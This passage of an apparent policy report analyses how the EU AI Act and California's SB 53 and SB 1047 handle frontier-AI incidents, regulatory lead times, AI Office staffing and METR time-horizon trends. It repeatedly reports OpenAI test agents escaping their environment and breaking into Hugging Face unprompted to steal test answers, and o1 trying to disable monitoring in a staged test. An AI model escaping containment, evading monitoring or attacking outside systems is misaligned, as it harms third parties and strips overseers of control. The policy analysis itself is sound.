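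The EU also received incident reports, which California did not require. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. OpenAI later filed a report on the German wiki. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the filing but would not say when it had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the agents took over the wiki in the spring and Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI was in contact with the Office about RubyGems but had filed no formal report when Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* appeared in September. That article notes that the Act doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before providers must report it.

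The Code of Practice partly fills this gap for signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies whether or not anyone is hurt. This fits the events of 2026 much better than SB 53's definition does. But the Code can't create a duty where the Act doesn't apply.

### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market. Legislators wanted to avoid regulating researchers until they had a product. They presumably assumed that a model still in testing could do little harm outside the laboratory, and the events of 2026 disproved that.

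Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident. Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably put it outside the reporting rules. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report it, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, argues that OpenAI had a duty to secure GPT-5.6 Sol and report serious incidents because the model was already available as a product in Europe.

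The argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol is good, but it depends on dates within a few weeks of each other. The limited release of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June, and the agents were active in both June and July, so the same model may have been in exempt testing when the episode began and on the market when it ended. The argument also does not apply to the second model, which OpenAI had not released. A developer whose escaped agents ran only on unreleased models would have a much stronger claim to the exemption.

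The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so applying it to a test that reached the internet without anyone planning it seems strained.

The Commission appears to be considering another approach, based on how the companies assessed risk. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The reasoning would be that a provider with models on the market must assess the risks its models create, including risks from how it handles them internally. The Commission would then not have to argue over whether a particular test was exempt, although a court might think this approach stretches the Act.

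Timing is also a problem, because providers of new models already had duties when the Hugging Face attack took place, but the power to fine them began only on 2 August. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bars a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offense, so a company could argue that a breach in May or July carried no fine. The Commission would have a stronger case against failures that continued into August or later, such as a missing report or an inadequate risk assessment that the company never corrected. Its November question about how the companies had changed their practices would help it build that case.

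### From dialogue to a fine

The AI Office can increase the pressure on a company in stages. The table shows the situation on 4 December 2026, when Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Stage | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | The main method until August 2026 |
| Formal request for information (Article 91) | First used on 24 August; further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn |
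| Evaluation of the model itself (Article 92) | None announced |
| Order to add safeguards, or to restrict or withdraw the model (Article 93) | None announced |
| Fine (Article 101) | None |

A company's legal position changes once the Commission moves from dialogue to a request. Before August, a provider could decline to answer. Virkkunen had said earlier in the year that answering requests and, where necessary, giving access to models would then "become mandatory", as Pisonero Hernández reported. The Commission can fine a company just for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer, without first completing the earlier stages in the table. It could therefore punish a false answer about the Hugging Face test even if it can't establish that the Act covered the test.

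The Office can evaluate a model if a company's documents are insufficient or if it suspects a systemic risk at EU level. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after these powers did, sets out the procedure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation covers how providers must grant access to a model, how the Commission chooses outside experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before a fine.

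The scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt an evaluation. A simple majority of its members can send the Commission a formal alert about a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI that improves itself.

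In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for the Office to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the EU needs to verify what companies tell it, since the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. Verification is the more urgent need at this stage, because the Commission is asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, and a company that missed its own agents' attack on Hugging Face may not know the answer.

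In early December, a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to begin that month or in January. Four months after the powers began, the EU had announced no findings against either company, no restrictions on a model and no fines.

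## How long rules and institutions take to build

The EU's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable 1,929 days, or about five years and three months, after the Commission proposed the AI Act. In California, 694 days passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect. These lead times run from the first proposal of a rule to the day a working institution can enforce it, so they don't depend on when anyone thinks a model became dangerous.

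### Where the time went

| Stage of the EU AI Act | Dates | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament and Council draft their positions | 21 April 2021 to 14 June 2023 | 784 | 41% |
| The institutions negotiate one text | 14 June to 9 December 2023 | 178 | 9% |
| Formal votes, signature and publication | 9 December 2023 to 1 August 2024 | 236 | 12% |
| Experts write the Code of Practice and companies prepare | 1 August 2024 to 2 August 2025 | 366 | 19% |
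| Grace period: duties without enforcement | 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026 | 365 | 19% |

The dispute with France, Germany and Italy over binding rules for models fell within the shortest stage. Parliament and the Council had spent more than four times as long as that settling their own positions, mostly on uses of AI such as hiring and policing, so the total overstates how long the model rules took. Parliament's position of June 2023 was the first to contain separate duties for developers of foundation models, and the lead time from that date is 1,145 days. Nearly two thirds of that time, 731 days, came after lawmakers had finished and the Act was in force.

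Some of that wait was unavoidable. The AI Office opened drafting of the Code 60 days after the Act entered into force, and the experts needed another 283 days to publish it. But the legislators chose to add the grace year, and could have let fines begin on the same day as the duties.

In California, SB 1047 lasted 235 days from introduction to veto. SB 53 was introduced 100 days after that veto. The governor signed it 265 days later, and it took effect 94 days after that. Senator Wiener added its safety framework requirements on 9 July 2025, only 176 days before they became binding on developers.

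California could move this quickly because it skipped the EU's last two stages. It needed no code of practice, since each developer writes its own framework, and no new enforcer, since the Attorney General's office already had lawyers. But it had only postponed some of the work, and in November 2026 Singer and colleagues were still advising the state on how to sort incident reports. If an institution counts as working only once it has settled such questions, California's lead time had passed 1,000 days by then and was still growing.

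### How long other rules have taken

The closest European comparison is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It took 2,312 days to go from the Commission's proposal on 25 January 2012 to application on 25 May 2018. The AI Act took about a year less, even though negotiators added a new subject halfway through. The GDPR also gave companies two years to prepare, but its duties and fines then began together.

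The GDPR left enforcement to national authorities, and Christoph notes that this fragmentation slowed it down. The AI Act avoids the problem for general-purpose models by letting the Commission fine their providers directly. Direct enforcement can still be slow. None of the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act led to a fine in the first year, even though the officials in charge had years of experience in competition law and more staff than the AI Office has. It is therefore normal that the Commission has not fined OpenAI or Anthropic after four months.

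In the United States, Congress often passes a broad law and leaves an agency to write the details, which adds to the time the law itself took. GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined 16 federal rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The average is only a rough guide because GAO had limited information and the rules varied widely. Agency officials told GAO that long-standing laws on paperwork and small businesses took more effort to comply with than the White House's newer requirements.

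Other counts are lower. The watchdog group Public Citizen found that rules with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year took an average of 2.4 years to finish, rising to 3.8 years for those finished in 2016, according to Safety+Health's *Public Citizen*. If the Commerce Department had started Biden's quarterly reporting rule the day he signed his order and taken 2.4 years, it would have finished in March 2026, some 14 months after Trump revoked the order. A rule with so small a burden might have taken less time, but the department had less than 15 months between the signing and the revocation.

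The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has regulated American workplaces since 1971. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) reports that OSHA's standards from 1981 to 2010 took more than seven years on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. The average rose from 70 months for the 24 standards of the 1980s to 118 months for the 23 standards of the 1990s, according to Safety+Health. A flowchart from OSHA allows 12 to 36 months for the preliminary work alone.

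Experts and officials blamed OSHA's delays on added procedures, changing priorities and strict court review. OSHA had a statute and a staff throughout those years, so the delays did not come from setting up a new agency. A frontier law that leaves its thresholds or tests to later rulemaking could face similar delays, though OSHA is an extreme case and its fastest standard took little more than a year.

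### Late standards and scarce evaluators

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depended on technical standards that did not yet exist. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Commission then proposed to tie the rules' start date to when the standards were ready. The amending law of July 2026 set fixed later dates instead.

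The Code of Practice took less than ten months to complete, though it too was late. Its chairs could work faster than a standards body, which seeks consensus among national delegations, because they took comments and then decided on the wording themselves. The tradeoff was that the Code has weaker legal status than a standard.

Rules for AI models can take effect without standards, but someone still has to test the models. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for the most capable models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as "thinner still". A shortage of outside evaluators directly weakens the EU's rules, because the Code excuses a company from outside evaluation if it can't find anyone qualified.

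METR is one of the few organizations that do this work, and it needs at least one to two weeks to run its standard test on a single model. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited. In spring 2026, the models without a result included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3.

Governments and AI companies compete for the same few experts. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its supply of evaluators, but AI companies have hired people from their own group, including an adviser who is now at OpenAI.

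### Staffing the AI Office

The AI Office opened in 2024, so it had about two years to prepare for enforcement. Five days before its powers began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. Other counts are slightly higher. A little earlier, Commissioner Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In the autumn, the New York Times reported that this unit had about 40 staff, a figure relayed by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The counts may differ because of departures or because of who was included.

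The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. To get there from 36, the Office would have to add about 28 people a year through the end of 2030. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, so the target is realistic only if it keeps up that pace, assigns nearly all new hires to general-purpose models and loses almost no one. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported 53 extra posts, but these were for additional enforcement tasks, which the 2026 amendment has since given the Office.

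The chairs of the Code's safety chapter expected it to concern 5 to 15 companies, so 36 officials would mean between two and seven for each. That is probably enough to read the companies' reports and ask sensible questions, but it is very few for testing the models as well, particularly since each company may release several a year.

Pay is only one reason the EU AI Office has grown slowly. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025, found salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000 in the Office's job postings. EU staff pay little tax, but top AI companies can offer technical workers seven-figure packages. Recruitment took months, and some applicants took other jobs while they waited. Staff also have to be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Many of Europe's specialists had already moved to the United States, or to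 cities such as London and Paris.

At that point the safety unit still had no head, even though the duties it was supposed to supervise had begun. The Office also lacked a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the job had closed in December 2024. Mätzler writes that it has since appointed one. The Code of Practice went from an opening meeting to a finished document while that post was empty. A deadline can force drafters to publish, but hiring also depends on a qualified person accepting a job in Brussels.

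### Why the British and American institutes were faster

Britain's AI Security Institute started in 2023 and had about 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical, though Britain had no frontier AI law for it to enforce. The EU's AI Office had roughly half as many people at about the same time to cover more than a hundred responsibilities.

The British government gave the institute £100 million at the start, more than double the €46.5 million that Transformer reports for the AI Office. The institute could pay above ordinary civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, compared it to a start-up inside government. It recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and at least two members of the AI Office joined it in 2025. Its testing software, Inspect, became good enough that METR adopted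 it for its evaluations.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was built inside NIST, which already had offices, a budget and a reputation for technical work. Its first testing agreements came ten months after Biden's order. They required only the consent of both parties, without the legal basis, comment period and defense against any court challenge that a binding rule needs.

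So both institutes were fast partly because they lacked power. Because they couldn't punish companies, they didn't have to offer a right of appeal, and companies had less reason to treat them as opponents. Their hiring rules and money were separate advantages, which the EU could copy without giving up any of its powers. Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that he found it hard to understand why the AI Office was so much less ambitious.

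When access is voluntary, the company decides its limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers can't check the reasoning. When companies' voluntary documents fell short that autumn, the AI Office could demand more, an option CAISI doesn't have.

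The two kinds of body share some of the work and could share more. The British institute, CAISI, the EU and other governments belong to an international network that is developing common evaluation methods. A regulator that could rely on another government's tests would need fewer testers of its own.

### How far models move in twelve months

A year is a short time in which to build a regulator. To compare it with the pace of AI, it helps to have a measure of model progress that runs over several years. METR's time horizon is the best known. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR works it out as follows:

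1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and estimates the time where it has no reliable measurement.
2. The model attempts each task several times, usually six.
3. METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t.
4. The time horizon, h, is the point at which that chance is 50%.

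The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work and not how long a model can run by itself, since models usually finish much faster than people do. Nor does a model succeed half the time on every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

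According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of November 2026, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Over the twelve months of the EU's grace period, that rate gives

2^(12 / 3.6) = 2^3.33 ≈ 10

Companies subject to the EU's rules had duties that were not yet enforced for about as long as the best models took to go from two-hour tasks to twenty-hour ones. At the same rate, task length would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in the 94 days between the signing of SB 53 and its taking effect, and by a factor of 100 over a two-year transition like the GDPR's.

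The figure of ten is approximate. METR put the time horizon of the best public models at about one hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours in November 2026. Those two points imply a doubling every 4.2 months, or about a sevenfold rise in a year, though the later figure comes from newer and harder tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A change of that size would put the yearly rise between 8 and 13 times.

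The horizon of any one model is much less certain. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed.

### Why the rate does not reach back to 2021

It is tempting to apply the same sum to the whole history of the AI Act. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would have grown nearly 200,000-fold between April 2021 and August 2026. But progress was slower in the early years, as the estimates of METR (2026) from January show:

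| Models included | Doubling time | Rise in twelve months at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| METR's report of November 2026 | 3.6 months, about 110 days | 10 times |

At the long-run doubling time of 196 days, the time horizon grows about 900-fold over the Act's lead time. As a check, extrapolating backward from 27 hours in November 2026 with a 3.6-month doubling time gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds in March 2023, but METR measured about three and a half minutes.

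Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began improving faster around when companies released the first reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and works best where a computer can check them. That method was not driving progress when the Commission wrote its proposal, so today's rate can't be applied to 2021, and it may not hold in 2028. The January figure for models since 2024 was faster than the November figure, which suggests that the rate depends a good deal on the tasks and period chosen.

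### What a time horizon leaves out

A tenfold longer time horizon does not make a model ten times as capable, let alone ten times as dangerous. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

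The measure also covers a narrow kind of work, so nobody could have used METR's chart to judge the danger from biological weapons. A METR note on the measure's limits (2026), written by one of its main authors, gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen. Laboratory biology is even further from the work the measure covers. By METR's January estimates, o3 had a horizon of about two hours, some 35 times that of GPT-4. Yet in the laboratory trial of 2025, novices who could use o3 and similar models completed the core tasks no more often than those with only the internet.

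Real office work is harder for models than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success and found that benchmark-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure for work inside the company and 41 times longer than Google's. METR's November report also included tasks that need judgment. Models designed new evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models such as Opus 5.5 came closer to an acceptable standard than models from a year earlier.

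For cyberattacks the bias may run the other way, with the 50% horizon understating what a model can do for a criminal. METR's tasks include cybersecurity, and a program that breaks into a network can check whether it has succeeded. The METR author points out that some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, but an attacker can accept a much lower rate. If an attempt costs little and a failure goes unnoticed, a model that succeeds three times in ten is already useful.

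Loss of control depends on both what a model can do and what it tries to do. A longer horizon makes a break-in like the one at Hugging Face more feasible, because the agents had to carry out many steps in a row, but it doesn't predict whether a model will attempt one.

METR has also had trouble keeping up with the models. In May 2026 it added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks, and it published results from harder tasks 196 days later. Its January set had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. Timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive, and each new set has to be harder than the last.

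## Whether to pass laws before a capability is shown

Since 2023, supporters of early frontier AI laws have argued that if rules take years to develop and models improve severalfold in a single year, a legislature that waits for proof of a danger will often finish too late. Many opponents accept that lawmaking is slow but doubt that anyone can write a good rule for a danger nobody has yet observed.

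### The lead-time argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. A rule takes some time, L, to get from first proposal to enforcement.
2. Evidence of a dangerous capability gives some warning, W, before the capability does serious harm.
3. For frontier AI, L is longer than W.
4. Serious harm in the gap would cost more than a rule that turns out to be unnecessary or badly aimed.
5. Lawmakers should therefore start before the evidence arrives.

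If they start only when it arrives, the rule is late by L − W.

The first three steps appear in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies. They wrote that uncertainty about the best approach should not delay action, because a regulatory regime takes a long time to establish and AI moves fast. They also expected little warning, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed until after release. Their examples included the three dangers that Biden's order listed three months later.

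The fourth step comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They argued that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation", noting that governments took decades to confront climate change. They didn't estimate either cost, and which is larger depends on the rule. The quarterly reports Biden required would have taken each large developer about two months of one employee's time a year, so little would be wasted if the alarm proved false. A ban on releasing a model could cost its developer far more. The fourth step is therefore much stronger for reporting duties than for limits on release.

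On 31 October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months. The company had warned a year earlier that models might pose real risks in cyberattacks and weapons within two to three years. It now thought those risks were substantially closer, although it still described the uplift from models as relatively small. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it offered its own safety policy as a prototype for the law.

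The forecast held up on cyberattacks. Anthropic discovered the Chinese spying campaign about two years after its first warning, and it announced Mythos Preview 23 days before the eighteen-month deadline of 30 April 2026. By that deadline, SB 53 was in force, New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act, and the EU had imposed duties that it could not yet enforce, but Congress had passed no frontier AI law. Anthropic had also warned that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation". The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control letter 43 days after the deadline.

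One way to estimate how much warning the evidence gave is to count the months between an early sign of each danger and a more serious event.

| Danger | Early sign | More serious event | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | OpenAI rates o1 medium risk, September 2024 | Anthropic can't rule out the capability in Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 8 months |
| Cyberattack | Models begin to complete expert-level hacking challenges, April 2025 | Anthropic discovers the spying campaign, September 2025 | 5 months |
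| Loss of control | OpenAI reports that o1 tried to disable monitoring in a staged test, December 2024 | Hugging Face reports the break-in, July 2026 | 19 months |

SB 53 took just under twelve months from introduction to taking effect. A legislature that started at the early sign of each danger and worked at that speed would have been late for the first two and in time for the third. The EU took 38 months from the Parliament's first text on foundation models to enforcement, and at that pace it would have been late for all three.

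These figures support the third step, but hindsight makes the signs look clearer than they were. In December 2024, few people would have read a 5% result in an artificial test as a warning of a real break-in. Someone who accepts expert forecasts as evidence had more warning, because Anderljung and colleagues described all three dangers in July 2023. Much of the disagreement about early laws is about whether a forecast is enough to justify a law.

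### The case for waiting

A law written too early may target the wrong thing, and companies then have to spend money and staff time complying with it before anyone understands the risk. The mistake lasts longer if the law is hard to change.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which wanted action. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes what happened when the company wrote safety requirements for its own future models. Requirements that mattered little could take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the largest risks were not on the list. A company can fix such mistakes by rewriting its own policy, but fixing them in a statute would require the legislature to amend it. Amodei gives this as the reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047 and for Anthropic's decision to support transparency laws first.

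Amodei no longer thinks transparency is enough. Anthropic now proposes mandatory outside testing of large models for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei also worries that policymakers' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. Waiting gave him a clearer idea of what to regulate, but no American law on frontier models yet requires the tests he wants.

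Dean Ball, a policy writer who later drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, was one of SB 1047's best-known critics. In a message reproduced in the Marginal Revolution post *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he mocked the bill's references to models that commit crimes on their own and weights that escape from data centers as "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". He also objected that developers would have to guarantee that a general-purpose tool had no hazardous capability. Lawmakers later addressed much of this objection by replacing the guarantee with a duty of reasonable care.

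Later events have weakened the first objection. OpenAI's agents broke into another company without anyone telling them to, although the reported damage was far below the tens of millions of dollars in Ball's example. In a June 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball said that dangerous cyber capabilities had arrived roughly when he expected, and that cyber and biological risks were "clearly not fake anymore". He praised the transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois for their similar wording and the spread of independent auditing. By August he was working for OpenAI. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), Ball accepts that a small class of serious risks requires collective action, which he wants to keep "as narrow and modest as possible".

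Ball's current position is therefore closer to SB 53 than to having no law. He had begun to shift soon after the veto, when he told Lawfare that transparency about safety plans was a good idea that came out of SB 1047.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have changed their view less. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, summarizes their position as being that anything done today about superintelligence will turn out to have been mistargeted, and notes that they cite SB 1047 as an example of an overly aggressive law. Their essay of May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, asks for a stronger justification the more a measure has of three features:

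- it restricts conduct because of harm that has not yet happened
- it burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products
- it bypasses the normal process of lawmaking

They argue that restricting the best models delays access to their abilities by a few months at most, because open models with similar abilities soon follow. They would instead focus on resilience, or making society harder to attack. Their examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, paying people who report software flaws, and helping hospitals and schools test their own systems. As a precedent, they cite automated tools that have long found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a standard part of defense.

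This is a good argument about misuse, though a few months can be valuable, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders that time. The argument applies much less to loss of control. The damage at Hugging Face came from the agents of the company that a rule would have burdened, not from an outsider misusing a product.

Building resilience also takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the federal government has an underwhelming record on resilience, because the work needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies. Their own test also counts against waiting to pass laws. SB 1047 had the first two features in the test but lacked the third, because it passed through a legislature. The export-control letter of June 2026 had all three, and officials turned to it when no law gave them a way to review a model.

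Ball describes that episode as improvisation. He says the administration gave about 90 minutes' notice and then changed its explanation. Officials first complained that they couldn't reach Amodei, then cited a way around the safeguards, and later cited access for a China-linked company, which Ball identifies as South Korea's SK Telecom. He thinks they chose the first tool that would take the model off the market. If a legislature waits, a few officials may therefore have to make the first decision in a hurry.

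Critics also claim that early rules are hard to undo. In 2025 Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* compared SB 53 with an older state law that had led to years of court battles and that California was still trying to escape. Frontier rules have so far been easier to undo than this suggests. Trump revoked Biden's order in a day, New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules six days before they were due. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident supports the critics better. Lawmakers have known since August 2026 that the definition didn't cover the Hugging Face attack, and an ordinary bill can't fix it before 2028.

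### The evidence dilemma

Singer and colleagues call this choice an evidence dilemma. Governments that respond too early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks.

California's 2025 working group proposed starting with a law meant mainly to gather information, an idea Singer and colleagues developed in their 2026 report. Under this "trust, but verify" approach, companies disclose their safety practices and incidents, and officials check the claims and use what they learn to write later rules. Such a law is useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small, and it imposes little burden if the fears were mistaken.

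Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that the working group's recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had rejected when he vetoed SB 1047, but left out any serious discussion of legal liability.

Critics doubt that disclosure is enough. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles and found only partial or vague alignment, because the law requires companies to state their intentions but not to prove that their safeguards work. It concluded that SB 1047 would have scored higher on several principles, partly because it would have required audits and limited releases.

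The first year exposed a more basic difficulty with using a law to collect evidence about incidents: lawmakers must define an incident before they have seen one. SB 53 set a high threshold for reporting. Mission Local reports that at the August 2026 hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met that threshold when the law passed. The evidence that changed minds in 2026 came mostly from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, the British institute's tests, Hugging Face's notice, and investigators whom OpenAI chose to let in, rather than from reports required by the law.

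A reporting law passed before a capability is shown should define incidents broadly and let officials discard trivial reports. The state will waste some time on paperwork if the definition is too broad, but a definition that is too narrow may leave it unaware that incidents are going unreported.

### Would SB 1047 have made a difference?

California's legislature passed SB 1047 before the evidence arrived, so the bill offers a test of the lead-time argument. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack, since a company could trigger it in several ways. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by "about two years".

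The bill's text mostly supports Wiener on reporting. It defined a safety incident as a failure of critical controls, or a model acting unprompted, that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was injured. Both descriptions fit, because OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked a company without being told to. OpenAI could still have argued that stealing the answers to a test did not increase the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The bill would also have applied only if the models exceeded its thresholds for training compute and cost.

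If it did apply, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report. Counted from its announcement on 21 July, the deadline would have been 24 July, twelve days before the latest date under SB 53. The more important date is in May, when OpenAI first noticed irregular activity. A report then might have alerted the state before the agents reached Hugging Face, but only if OpenAI had recognized what it was seeing.

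It is much less likely that the bill would have prevented the attack. Its ban on using an unreasonably risky model exempted evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. It also required developers to be able to shut a model down, but that helps only if the developer knows something is wrong. Hugging Face stopped this attack before OpenAI had publicly identified its own models as the cause. Audits might have found weak monitoring, but the first ones were due only during 2026.

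**Speed.** The estimate of two years is about right as an average, but the gain varies from one duty to another:

| Duty | Start under SB 1047 | What happened instead | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan, protection for whistleblowers | January 2025 | California, January 2026 | 1 year |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | January 2025 | New York and Illinois, January 2027 | 2 years |
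| Yearly outside audits | January 2026 | Illinois, January 2028 | 2 years |
| State body for frontier models | January 2026 | New York, ready for January 2027 | About 1 year |
| Ability to shut a model down | January 2025 | California, January 2028 at the earliest by an ordinary bill | At least 3 years |

A lawsuit could have delayed these dates. In August 2024 a federal appeals court kept part of another California law on hold because it probably compelled speech. That law required online businesses to assess and report the risks their products posed to children. An AI developer could have challenged SB 1047's requirement to publish safety plans on similar grounds. Ball expects Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which labeled the company a supply chain risk in early 2026, to last until the summer of 2027 if it reaches the Supreme Court. A comparable suit against a law signed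 in September 2024 could have lasted until about the start of 2026. If a judge had suspended the law's main duties during the suit, California would have lost much of its head start.

Politics might also have reduced the gain. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 protected state AI laws when no state had a frontier law in force. A stricter California law might have increased support for preemption, though probably not enough to reverse that vote.

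Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom in August 2024 to oppose the bill, calling the concerns behind it hypothetical. After the Hugging Face attack, most of them declined to comment or didn't reply. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret their opposition. Khanna argued that regulation belongs at the federal level and called for a federal AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the incident.

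A single national law would be better than fifty state laws, but no federal bill was close to passing in 2024 or 2026. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no AI safety bill had enough support that September. Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the warnings a hoax. Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's seat in November, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*, so he will be able to make his case in Congress.

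The bill's record as an early law is mixed. Its 2024 definition of an incident fits the events of 2026 better than the one California adopted a year later, so writing early did not in itself lead to the wrong target. But its fixed minimum training cost is the kind of detail that critics expected to go out of date.

### Designs meant to shorten the lag

Governments have tried several ways to act early without committing themselves to a guess.

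Bengio and colleagues wanted duties that start automatically when a model reaches a capability milestone and relax if progress slows. Legislators could then agree on the duties in advance, and the law would lag behind the capability only by the time a test takes. Companies have tried this in their safety frameworks, and it worked quickly for Claude Opus 4. The weakness is in who sets the milestone. As amended by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53 makes the thresholds in a company's framework binding, but the company chooses them. The NSA's threshold under Trump's order is classified, and developers take part voluntarily. None of the American or European laws sets a public capability threshold of its own.

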